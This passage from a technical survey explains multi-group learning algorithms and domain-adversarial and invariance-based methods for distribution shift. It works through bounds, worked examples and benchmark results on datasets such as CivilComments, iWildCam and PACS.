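Rothblum and Yona point out that the goal is easy to reach for disjoint groups, because a developer can train one predictor for each group and use whichever applies. A developer can also cut overlapping groups into disjoint cells, and a predictor that is close to the best in every cell is close to the best in every original group. But eight identities give 256 cells, many with few or no comments. Multi-group learning tries to avoid these sparse cells by training on whole groups. Because $\mathcal{H}$ may contain no predictor that meets all the standards,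 $f$ can be more complicated, such as a list or mixture of predictors from $\mathcal{H}$.

One limit on how well this fits CivilComments is that the predictor needs a comment's group labels when it is in use, whereas group DRO needs them only in training. This may be a small obstacle, because Koh and colleagues expect identity mentions to be fairly easy to predict from the text.

The other condition, that a group be defined by its inputs alone, is more restrictive. "Comments that mention Christians" is a group in this theory, but "toxic comments that mention Christians" is not. If labels could define groups, always answering "toxic" would be perfect on the toxic comments and always answering "non-toxic" would be perfect on the rest, so only a flawless classifier could match both. Rothblum and Yona cite a related result from online learning, that no learner can guarantee the multi-group goal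 when the loss is the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

A guarantee for the eight identities therefore does not apply to the 16 WILDS groups. About 9% of the test comments that mention Christians are toxic, so a model that labeled every comment in this group non-toxic would have an error rate of about 9% but miss every toxic comment.

### Lists and mixtures

In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu give two ways to build the predictor. An algorithm called Prepend builds a list of rules:

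1. Train one predictor on all the data.
2. Search for a group and a benchmark predictor that beats the current list on that group by more than a set tolerance.
3. Put the rule "if the example is in this group, use this predictor" at the front of the list.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such pair.

On the 160 comments, Prepend starts with "always negative", which is right for 100 of them. "Positive" is 20 points more accurate in A, so Prepend adds a "positive" rule for A to the list. That rule gets the 40 shared comments wrong. "Negative" is now 40 points more accurate in B than the current list, so Prepend puts a "negative" rule for B in front of the rule for A. The finished list labels every comment correctly.

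The procedure must stop because each new rule lowers the average loss over the whole training set. If every group contains at least 10% of the data and the tolerance is five points, each rule lowers that average by at least half a point, so there can be at most 200 rules.

Tosh and Hsu prove that a simpler method, ranking the rules in advance by group size and each predictor's loss in each group, cannot work in general. They construct two situations in which these figures are all the same, but every list falls at least 12.5 points short of some group's benchmark in at least one of them. The right order depends on what happens where the groups overlap, which totals for each group do not show.

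Their other method uses "sleeping experts", a technique for combining predictors that are each active on only some examples. Each expert pairs a group with a benchmark predictor and is awake only for examples in that group. The learner goes through the training examples one at a time, predicts with a weighted mixture of the awake experts, then shifts weight towards those that did well. For each new example, the final predictor picks one of the learner's past mixtures at random. This predictor is harder to inspect than a list, but the method needs less data.

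### How the data requirement grows

With high probability, the excess error of the mixture on a group with $n_g$ training examples is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{G}|\,|\mathcal{H}|)}{n_g}},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ and $|\mathcal{H}|$ are the numbers of groups and benchmark predictors. A learner that knew in advance which group mattered, and trained on that group alone, would have the same bound without $|\mathcal{G}|$. With 1,000 benchmark predictors, going from 16 groups to a million raises the logarithm from 9.7 to 20.7, so each group needs about twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

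The bounds for group DRO grew at least in proportion to the number of groups, so this looks like a great improvement. Much of the difference comes from overlap. If the smallest group has a share $\gamma$ of the data, the mixture needs a total sample of order

$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal{G}|\,|\mathcal{H}|)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

When groups overlap, each example can count towards many of them, so a million groups can each contain a tenth of the data. If the groups are disjoint, they contain at most a millionth of the data on average, so $1/\gamma$ is at least a million and the linear growth returns.

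Prepend needs more data, of order $\log(|\mathcal{G}||\mathcal{H}|)/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^3)$. These formulas show how the sample size grows, but they are of little use for planning how much data to collect. If each group makes up at least 10% of the data and the tolerance is ten percentage points, the constants in Tosh and Hsu's proof give a sufficient sample of more than four billion examples for Prepend.

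Counting groups doesn't work when there are infinitely many, such as the groups "comments longer than $t$ words" for every number $t$. Given a short comment and a long one, such a group can contain both, neither, or only the long one, but never only the short one. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a collection of groups is the largest number of examples for which the collection can produce every pattern of membership, so it is one in this case. On $n$ examples, a collection with VC dimension $d$ produces at most roughly $n^d$ patterns, so $d\log n$ can replace the logarithm of the number of groups in a bound. Tosh and Hsu prove a bound of this kind for Prepend.

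Their mixture is harder to extend in this way because it keeps a separate weight for each group. So the fastest method needed a finite list of groups, and the method for infinite collections was slower. Three 2026 papers narrow this gap.

### When every group has a perfect predictor

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, study the favourable case in which each group has some benchmark predictor that makes no errors on it, though different groups may need different predictors. The error in a group then falls roughly as $1/n_g$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so halving it takes about twice as much data rather than four times. Tosh and Hsu had shown this for finite collections of groups, and this paper extends the result to infinite collections with finite VC dimension.

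The method considers every labelling of the inputs that agrees, within each group, with some benchmark predictor, and picks any that fits the training data. This set of labellings can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally lead to overfitting. The method still works because its guarantee applies to each group separately, and within a group each labelling behaves like a single benchmark predictor.

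Finding such a labelling is NP-hard, however, even when there are few groups and searching within $\mathcal{H}$ is easy. The predictors chosen for different groups have to agree wherever the groups overlap, and it is hard to satisfy all these constraints together. When the groups are few enough to list, Ardeshir and colleagues suggest fitting one predictor per group without requiring them to agree, then using sleeping experts to resolve the disagreements.

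Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, ask whether the remaining logarithmic factor in the error, $\log n / n$ for $n$ training examples, is necessary. Their algorithm lists all labellings of the training inputs and one new input that are possible under the same assumption, and links any two that differ on a single input. When two linked labellings both fit the known labels, the algorithm has to choose between them. It makes these choices in advance so that, within any group $g$, it rejects each labelling on no more than about $d_g$ of its links, where $d_g$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ inside the group. If each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to be the one with the missing label, the chance of an error in the group is at most $d_g/n$.

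This removes the logarithm for any one group chosen without looking at the training data. If the guarantee must hold for all groups at once, including one picked afterwards because the model did badly on it, a $\log n$ factor returns, and Bergam and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in general. A hospital that decides beforehand to evaluate a model on patients over 80 can therefore use the guarantee without the logarithm, but an auditor who searches for the worst group needs the one that includes it.

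Assuming perfect predictors is a strong assumption for toxic comments, because crowd workers disagree about what is toxic. Koh and colleagues suspect that the workers disagree more about some identities than others. Bergam and colleagues also extend their bounds to the general case, where the slower square-root rate applies.

### Learning without listing the groups

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, deals with the general case and with computation. The algorithm never lists the groups. It relies on an oracle, a subroutine that takes weighted examples and returns the best pair of a group and a benchmark predictor. In each round:

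1. The oracle, with some random noise added to its input, proposes many pairs that would have done better than the learner so far.
2. A new training example arrives. The learner picks a random pair from those whose group contains the example and uses that pair's prediction.
3. The learner records how the prediction turned out, which changes what the oracle will propose next.

The learner copies the proposed pairs, so on average the pairs cannot outperform it. If no pair gains much across the whole run, the average of the learner's predictors comes close to every group's benchmark. This takes on the order of $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the benchmark predictors. Okoroafor proves that, under mild conditions, no learner can improve on this order, even with unlimited computing time.

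In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the excess error multiplied by the group's share of the data, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. To guarantee the same excess error inside groups with a share of $\gamma$, the algorithm needs $1/\gamma^2$ times as many examples. For groups of 1%, the factor is 10,000, compared with 100 for Tosh and Hsu's mixture.

The oracle is also a strong requirement, because it must find the best group and predictor jointly. Even if it is easy to find the best predictor for a given group and the best group for a given predictor, alternating between the two searches can stop at a pair that is only locally best. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, no fast procedure can build the joint oracle from the two separate ones in general. The proof encodes max-cut, a known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets with as many links as possible between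 them. A learner might still reach the goal without solving the joint problem, but whether one can do so with the optimal amount of data is an open question.

The task becomes easier if each example belongs to at most $k$ groups and a program can list those groups. The groups' shares of the data then add up to at most $k$, so at most $k/\gamma$ groups can have a share of $\gamma$ or more. The learner can find these large groups from a sample, train one predictor for each, and combine the predictors with sleeping experts, using ordinary training as its only oracle. The factor for small groups also falls back to $1/\gamma$.

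CivilComments would qualify, since a comment can mention at most eight identities. Adding a group for every combination of mentions and non-mentions, such as "mentions women but not Muslims", would still be manageable, because there would be $3^8 = 6{,}561$ groups and each comment would belong to 256 of them.

### Searching for a badly served group

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the same construction gives about 3.5 billion groups. The data requirement hardly changes, because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 22, but checking every group would be very slow. Prepend and Okoroafor's algorithm both have to find a group on which the current model performs badly, and this search is the main computational obstacle.

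Kearns, Neel and colleagues studied the problem in 2018 as auditing for subgroup fairness. They wanted error rates, or rates of positive predictions, to be similar across very large collections of overlapping groups. Okoroafor summarises their result as showing that auditing is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the groups. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the class does clearly better than chance, without assuming that any rule fits perfectly.

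If we mark each comment by whether the model got it wrong, a group with unusually many errors is a rule that predicts the marks, so finding one is a classification problem with noisy labels. Such problems can be intractable in the worst case even for simple classes. Ardeshir and colleagues give the example of half-spaces, the sets on one side of a linear boundary. Auditors therefore have to use heuristics in practice. If a heuristic search finds no badly served group, there may be none, or the search may have missed one.

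Equalising error rates is also a different goal from that of multi-group learning. Rothblum and Yona warn that as the number of groups grows, a learner may be able to equalise their error rates only by making trivial predictions or by deliberately predicting less accurately for some groups.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem because perfectly accurate probabilities always satisfy it. It requires probabilities to be right on average at every predicted value within every group. For example, among comments that mention Muslims and receive a 70% probability of being toxic, about 70% should be toxic. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average label.

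Even the weaker condition can be informative when groups overlap. In the example with 160 comments, let the model predict probability $a$ for comments only in A, $b$ for shared ones and $c$ for those only in B. Multiaccuracy requires

$$0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.$$

Probabilities cannot be negative, so $b$ and $c$ must be zero and $a$ must be one. The two group averages are therefore enough to recover the correct rule, including for the overlap. This result depends on B having no positive comments. If a few were positive, many combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ would satisfy both equations.

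Like Prepend, multicalibration algorithms typically look for a group in which the predictions are off, correct them there, and repeat, so they face the same search problem. Okoroafor reports that relying on an oracle instead of unlimited computation can raise the number of examples needed for multicalibration by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, whereas multi-group learning has no such increase.

### From theorems to neural networks

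The sample bounds are proved for benchmark classes that are finite or have a limited VC dimension, and the efficient algorithms assume that training finds the best or nearly the best member of the class. Large neural networks fit both assumptions poorly, because their VC dimension can be so large that the bounds permit almost any error rate, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to find the best network.

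Prepend would also run into the zero-loss problem that disabled group DRO's weights. It compares losses on the training data, so if the first network classifies every training comment correctly, no other predictor can beat it in any group, and Prepend stops with the ERM model. A developer could compare losses on held-out comments instead, but then even the smallest groups would need enough of those comments for a reliable estimate. The rarest of the 16 CivilComments groups, toxic comments about other religions, has 520 comments in the test set, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Each new rule would add another network to train and store, unless the rules shared most of their layers.

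Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, tested multi-group learning on 12 US Census datasets, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or health insurance coverage. They used smaller models, namely linear models, decision trees and ensembles of trees. They grouped people, for example, by race, then sex within race, then age within both. Any two groups are either disjoint or nested, so the groups containing a given person form a single chain from the most general to the most specific.

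Their algorithm starts with one predictor for everybody and refines it from the top of this hierarchy down. It produces a decision tree and, for such groups, has the same error rate as the mixture of sleeping experts. In the experiments it consistently improved on a single ERM model and on separate models trained for each group. It was also at least as accurate as Prepend. The improvement over separate models supports the idea that small groups benefit from data outside them.

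Some comments mention women, some mention Muslims and some mention both, so these groups do not form a hierarchy. Splitting the comments first by whether they mention women and then by whether they mention Muslims would create a hierarchy, but the comments that mention Muslims would then be split between two separate groups.

The CivilComments results for deep networks come from training on disjoint groups and testing on overlapping ones. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. They left adapting their methods to overlapping groups to later work and could not say how much accuracy this might add. The remaining gap between average and worst-group accuracy may partly reflect noisier labels for some identities. They had too little data to check this for comments that mention Black people by training a separate model.

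## Domain classifiers as the number of domains grows

Domain-adversarial training learns one set of features in which all the groups look alike, whereas multi-group learning combines predictors that suit different groups. It uses the grouping to train a domain classifier, which predicts the group each example came from. As the number of groups grows, the classifier has more classes to tell apart and the features have to match across more groups.

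### One training step

Ganin and colleagues' network has a feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$, a label predictor and a domain classifier. A training step uses one labelled example from the source domain and one unlabelled example from the target domain.

1. The extractor computes features for both examples.
2. The label predictor uses the source example's features to predict its label, which gives a label loss $L_y$.
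3. The domain classifier uses each example's features to predict whether it came from the source or the target, which gives a domain loss $L_d$.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own loss.
5. The extractor adjusts its parameters to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

The last step relies on a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged. When the network works backwards to find how each parameter affected the domain loss, the layer multiplies the result by −1. With step size $\mu$, the extractor's update is

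$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

With a plus sign in front of $\lambda$, the extractor would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart.

Ganin and colleagues first tried domain-adversarial training on points in a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each label. The target domain was the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points, while the adversarial network classified both sets perfectly.

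For $K$ domains, the domain classifier needs $K$ outputs, and the other parts can stay the same. If all the training domains have labels, the label predictor can train on all of them, in the hope that the features also suit a domain absent from training. Researchers call this domain generalisation, whereas domain adaptation uses unlabelled data from the target domain.

### What the domain loss measures

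Suppose training samples the $K$ domains equally often, and the domain classifier is the best possible one for the current features $Z$. It then outputs the true probability of each domain $D$ given the features. Its average loss is the conditional entropy $H(D \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the features are known. Without the features, that uncertainty is $\log K$. The difference between the two is the mutual information $I(Z;D)$, so

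$$\min L_d = H(D \mid Z) = \log K - I(Z;D).$$

Raising the best classifier's loss is therefore the same as removing information about the domain. With $K$ domains, the loss reaches $\log K$ when no information is left, which is 0.69 for two domains and 5.49 for the 243 training cameras of iWildCam, the wildlife dataset in WILDS.

If the features revealed only whether a camera stood near water, and half the cameras did, the domain classifier's loss for 243 cameras would fall from 5.49 to 4.80. With two cameras, one near water, the same information would reduce the loss from 0.69 to zero. The reduction is 0.69 in both cases, but features that identify each of the 243 cameras would reduce the loss by 5.49, so the extractor's penalty would be about eight times as large. A value of $\lambda$ that works for two domains may therefore make the domain term overwhelm the label loss when there are hundreds.

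A trained domain classifier can at best match the ideal one, so $\log K$ minus its loss gives only a lower bound on the information the features contain about the domain. A loss close to $\log K$ can mean either that the features contain little of this information or that the classifier has not learned to use it. The second explanation becomes more plausible as domains are added. A batch of 32 photographs can cover at most 32 of the 243 cameras, so the classifier is seldom trained on an example from any particular camera.

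### When the domains have different label rates

Suppose 20% of the examples in one domain are positive and 80% in another, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both. The model must then predict "positive" for the same share $q$ of the examples in each domain. If the true share is $p$, at least $|q-p|$ of the predictions are wrong, so the two error rates add up to at least

$$|q-0.2| + |q-0.8| \ge 0.6.$$

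If 20% of the examples in one domain are positive and 80% in the other, a perfect classifier's predictions carry information about the domain. With invariant features, the model must predict "positive" at the same rate in both domains. If it is right about every example in the first domain, it therefore predicts "positive" for only 20% of the second and misses at least three quarters of the positives there.

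*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) studies this limit for groups of people with different base rates and concludes that the joint error grows as the representation hides the group better. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 30% in the example.

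Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related bound that also covers partly aligned features:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the source and the target. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. When the feature distributions are identical and the positive-label rates are 20% and 80%, the bound is only about 0.14, much weaker than the 0.6 from the direct argument.

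Both limits apply to every pair of domains. The error in the worst domain is at least half the largest difference in label rates between any two domains, so adding a domain can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. With several classes, the extreme case is two cameras that have no species in common. Under full invariance, their error rates add up to at least 100%.

Equal label rates do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct a source domain of points spread evenly between −1 and 0, with those above −½ positive, and a target domain between 1 and 2, with those below 1½ positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains perfectly. If the extractor adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 and no classifier can tell them apart. But every point then has opposite labels in the two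 domains, so a model with no errors on the source gets every target example wrong.

Ganin and colleagues justified their method with a bound that includes the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. In this example, that error is zero on the original inputs, but after the transformation the best classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%. Making the domains look alike can thus remove a condition the method relies on, that one classifier can be accurate on both domains.

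Zhao and colleagues also trained Ganin's network to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label distributions differ. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The label-rate limit predicts this decline, but mismatched classes like those in the interval example could also cause it. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

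### Aligning each class separately

One reply is to require only that the features of examples with the same label have the same distribution in both domains, as Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) do in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. The proportion of each label may differ between domains, and a perfect classifier satisfies the condition whatever those proportions are. If the condition holds and the model gets at most 10% of each class wrong in the source, the source and target error rates add up to at most 20%.

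In domain adaptation the target has no labels, so the developer cannot sort its examples by class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight the source examples instead, by

$$w_y = \frac{\text{share of label } y \text{ in the target}}{\text{share of label } y \text{ in the source}}.$$

If 20% of source examples and 80% of target examples are positive, each positive source example gets a weight of 4 and each negative one a weight of 0.25. The domain classifier then compares the weighted source with the target.

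The target's label rates have to be estimated from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of each class in the source and labels 74% of the target examples positive. If its error rates are the same in the target, the true share of positives there is 80%, because $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. This assumption holds if the features are already aligned within each class, so the weights and the features have to improve together.

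Matching the weighted distributions aligns the classes if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. In the interval example, the classes swap regions between the domains, so weighting cannot align them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to Ganin's method and to a variant called CDAN, which also gives the domain classifier the model's label predictions as input. Both methods improved, and they improved most when the label distributions differed greatly. Without the weights, CDAN is subject to the same lower bound as Ganin's method.

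When all the training domains have labels, the developer can give the domain classifier the true label along with the features. The classifier's best loss is then $H(D \mid Y) - I(Z; D \mid Y)$, so the extractor is not penalized for domain information that the label already carries. The difficulty is then getting enough data for each combination of label and domain. In iWildCam, 182 species and 243 training cameras make 44,226 combinations. With around 630 photographs per camera, each combination has three or four on average, and combinations in which the species never passed the camera have none.

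### Several groupings of the same data

A developer might want to group wildlife photographs by site, season and camera model at the same time. A single domain classifier that predicts the full combination would need $K^J$ classes for $J$ groupings of $K$ values each, which is 1,000 for three groupings of ten. Alternatively, $J$ separate classifiers could each predict one grouping, with only 30 outputs in total for the same example. Overlapping groups can be described the same way, with membership in each group treated as a yes-or-no grouping. The eight identities in CivilComments would need either eight two-way classifiers or one with 256 classes.

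Separate classifiers for site and season can miss information that appears only when the two are considered together. Suppose researchers put out bait at the north site in summer and at the south site in winter, and take the same number of photographs in each of the four combinations of site and season.

| Site | Season | Bait in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| North | Summer | yes |
| North | Winter | no |
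| South | Summer | no |
| South | Winter | yes |

Bait appears in half of the photographs from each site and half of those from each season. If the features record only whether bait is present, a site classifier and a season classifier both do no better than guessing. Their losses are already at the maximum, $\log 2$, so training against them does not push the extractor to remove information about bait. A classifier for the combination of site and season can use bait to narrow four possibilities to two, which lowers its loss from $\log 4$ to $\log 2$. If bait attracts foxes, the model can use it as a shortcut for predicting them, and the two separate penalties do not prevent this.

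Site and season can be modeled as independent fair bits $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the feature depends on their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The feature has no mutual information with either bit alone but has one bit of mutual information with the pair.

The chain rule for mutual information suggests a remedy:

$$I(Z; D_1, D_2) = I(Z; D_1) + I(Z; D_2 \mid D_1).$$

The season classifier should receive the site as well as the features. It can then predict summer from "north" and "bait", so the extractor has to remove information about the bait from the features. With $J$ groupings of $K$ groups each, training one such classifier per grouping avoids an output layer with $K^J$ classes. But the last classifier may still have to learn a different rule for each of the $K^{J-1}$ combinations of the other groupings, which requires examples of every combination.

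Separate penalties can also count the same information twice. If the researchers visited each site in only one season, site and season would be the same grouping, and the loss would penalize the extractor twice for any trace of it. The developer would have to adjust $J$ values of $\lambda$ to compensate.

### The shrinkage argument

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that invariance becomes more costly with every domain added. They consider features that maximise

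$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I\big(Z; D \mid Y,\, D \in \{i,j\}\big).$$

The first term is the information about the label. The sum penalises information that tells any two domains apart once the label is known. It has one term for each pair of domains, which makes three terms for three domains and 136 for 17. None of these terms can be negative, so adding a domain cannot raise the objective for any given features, and so cannot raise its best value. If the best features satisfy every constraint exactly, the penalties are zero and the best value equals the label information, which therefore cannot increase as domains are added.

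The proof assumes that adding a domain to the training data does not change how much given features reveal about the label. In practice, a new domain changes the mixture of examples. For example, adding clear daylight photographs to blurred night ones could make the same features more informative.

The conclusion also allows for no loss, since features that work in every domain can satisfy any number of constraints. If information is lost, some of it may come from shortcuts, which the method is meant to remove. Similarly, adding a group in group DRO can never lower the largest training loss, but it may still improve the model on new data.

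Another theorem by Nguyen and colleagues compares full invariance with invariance within subsets of domains. In its proof, a variable $X_1$ equals the label, 1 or −1, in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4. A second variable $X_2$ is noise in domains 1 and 2 and equals the label in domains 3 and 4. They conclude that features invariant across all four domains must suppress at least one of these signals, while separate features for domains 1 and 2 and for domains 3 and 4 can keep both.

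The loss in accuracy depends on the noise. If the noise is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum $X_1 + X_2$ has the same distribution, given the label, in all four domains. The sum identifies the label when the two variables agree, which is half the time, and guessing on the rest brings accuracy to 75%. No classifier that uses only $X_1$ and $X_2$ can do better when the four domains are equally common. The separate features reach 100% only because other information shows which pair of domains the example belongs to.

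### From three to 17 domains

Nguyen and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the effect of adding domains. The model has to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that recognised every digit would score about 75%. Each domain has its own rotation and its own correlation between colour and label. In the test domain, the digits are upright and the colour is uninformative.

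The alignment method was CORAL, which matches feature statistics directly, without a domain classifier. The table gives test accuracy (%) for the weakest and strongest of five penalty settings and for MESSI, the researchers' own method.

| Training domains | CORAL, weakest penalty | CORAL, strongest penalty | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.84 | 50.79 | 50.79 |
| 5 | 50.79 | 50.79 | 57.14 |
| 7 | 68.45 | 59.95 | 74.00 |
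| 9 | 71.96 | 64.89 | 75.31 |
| 11 | 70.44 | 67.69 | 74.80 |
| 13 | 71.00 | 66.17 | 74.10 |
| 15 | 70.20 | 62.81 | 74.99 |
| 17 | 69.38 | 59.78 | 73.45 |

With three domains, all the methods performed close to chance. The repeated score of 50.79% suggests that the models gave every image the same answer. Adding more domains helped a great deal, presumably because they showed that colour and rotation were unreliable.

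Accuracy declined beyond nine or eleven domains, falling from a peak of 67.69% to 59.78% with the strongest penalty and from 71.96% to 69.38% with the weakest. The total number of training examples was fixed, so each domain's share shrank from a third of the data to a seventeenth. Having so few examples per domain may explain some of the decline, but there is no run without a penalty to show how much.

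Comparing the penalties at the same number of domains avoids this problem, because both models then have the same number of examples per domain. The strongest penalty was 8.5 points behind the weakest with seven domains, 2.8 points behind with 11, and 9.6 points behind with 17. The increase from 11 to 17 domains supports the claim that strong alignment becomes more harmful as domains are added, but the gap shrank between seven and 11.

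### Photographs with few domains and with many

Domain classifiers can do badly even with few domains. DomainBed is a collection of benchmarks in which a model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. In one of these benchmarks, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The table shows the accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues list for ResNet-50, a standard image network. DANN is the usual abbreviation for Ganin's method.

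| Benchmark | Training domains | ERM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 3 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 3 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 43.8 |
| DomainNet | 5 | 41.6 | 31.6 | 39.2 |
| Average | | 59.8 | 52.2 | 58.1 |

DANN scored below ERM on every benchmark, by 7.6 points on average. These scores are baselines for MESSI rather than a dedicated test of DANN. There were only three to five training domains, so a large number of domains cannot explain the gap.

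*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why plain ERM frequently outperforms methods based on causal invariance on realistic benchmarks. The training domains usually do not contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly in the domain where the model will be used.

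For a test with hundreds of domains, Nguyen and colleagues used the 243 training cameras of iWildCam. They compared MESSI with two other mixture-of-experts models, GMoE and OMoE. Such models contain several sub-networks, the experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes to a prediction. On photographs from new cameras, MESSI had a macro F1 score of 33.2, compared with 28.0 for OMoE and 26.7 for GMoE. (Macro F1 gives every species equal weight.)

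Each training step used eight photographs from each of four cameras, so it could compare at most six of the 29,403 possible pairs of cameras. Over 150,000 steps, each pair came up about 31 times on average. Even then, two cameras could contribute to the alignment loss only if the batch contained the same species from both. The comparison included no ERM, CORAL or domain-adversarial model, so it shows that MESSI can train with hundreds of domains, but not how a domain classifier with 243 outputs would have performed.

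### Invariance within subsets of domains

MESSI aligns features of the same class across domains, separately for each expert. The more an expert handles a class in two domains, the more strongly the loss aligns that expert's features for the class between the two domains. The developer does not have to specify which domains belong together.

The resulting subsets have soft boundaries, because even a pair of domains that an expert hardly handles gets an alignment weight of at least 0.25. The weight is the product of two sigmoid functions, each at least one half. At the setting used for iWildCam, the largest possible weight is 0.96, so the method aligns some pairs up to almost four times as strongly as others.

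Nguyen and colleagues tested the components on PACS, using the same architecture throughout. A mixture of experts without alignment reached 89.1%. Aligning all the domains lowered this to 87.1%, and aligning randomly chosen subsets gave 87.0%. Aligning subsets chosen by the router gave 89.0%, which avoided most of that loss but did not improve on training without alignment. The score rose to 90.9% only with two extra terms that push the router towards confident and balanced choices.

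*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to invariant risk minimisation. Suppose $Y = X_1 + cX_2$ plus noise, where $c$ is 1 in some domains and −1 in others. A predictor that must be invariant across all the domains can use only $X_1$. If the developer separates the domains by the value of $c$, the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ is stable within each subset, and a predictor can use both variables.

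Finding the right subset by trial takes a lot of computation, because 17 domains have 131,071 non-empty subsets and 243 domains have about $10^{73}$. Choraria and colleagues therefore use other information to judge which domains are similar. For house prices, they trained on homes built between 1910 and 1970, with each decade as a domain, and tested on those built between 1970 and 2010. The table gives the mean squared error on standardised prices.

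| Training | Years | Average error | Worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Dropping the two oldest decades helped ERM as well, and the two methods have almost the same average error on the later decades, so much of the benefit came from more relevant data. Invariance within the subset did give a further improvement in the worst decade, though.

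Overlap can indicate which domains are similar. In MetaShift, a collection of photographs with tags such as "cat" and "rug", one picture can belong to several sets. Choraria and colleagues measured how close two sets are by the share of pictures they have in common, then applied the invariance penalty only to training sets close to the test set. This gave an average accuracy of 73%, compared with 62% for ERM. But they ran each experiment only three times, and the standard deviation between runs reached 18 points for both methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

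A few labelled examples from the target domain could also help to choose among candidate subsets. Kostin and colleagues study a related choice in linear regression, among predictors that use different sets of variables. If the best of $M$ candidates has an error at least $\Delta$ below the others, identifying it takes on the order of $\log M / \Delta$ labelled target examples, provided that the source data are plentiful and the inputs do not shift too much. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 only triples this number. When the candidates are nearly equally good, no method can reliably pick the best from a small sample.

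### Domains on a continuous scale

Some domains have a natural order, such as patients' ages. A domain classifier with a separate class for every age treats 40 and 41 as no more alike than 40 and 80. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (Wang, He and Katabi, 2020) replaces the classifier with a regression model, trained with squared error, that predicts the domain index $u$, here the patient's age. The model needs only one output however many ages there are. The feature extractor is trained to maximize the model's error.

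The regression model's best prediction is the average age of patients with the given features. Its error is largest when that average is the same for all features, but the features can still reveal information about age. Suppose one feature value occurs only in patients aged 50 and another occurs equally often at ages 20 and 80. The average age is 50 for both values, so the regression model predicts 50 for both, even though the feature separates the 50-year-olds from the other patients.

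In a second version, the model predicts both the mean and the variance of the age, which exposes the difference in this example. Features could still reveal the age through a distribution that has the same mean and variance but is skewed. Wang and colleagues suggest richer probability models for such cases, but found that the simple version often works well in practice.

The index can have several dimensions, such as age, blood pressure and activity level. The model then has one output per dimension instead of the $K^J$ classes of a joint classifier. These outputs can miss correlations between dimensions. In the bait example, if site and season are coded as 0 and 1, their correlation depends on whether bait is visible but their means and variances don't, so the model would have to predict the correlation too.

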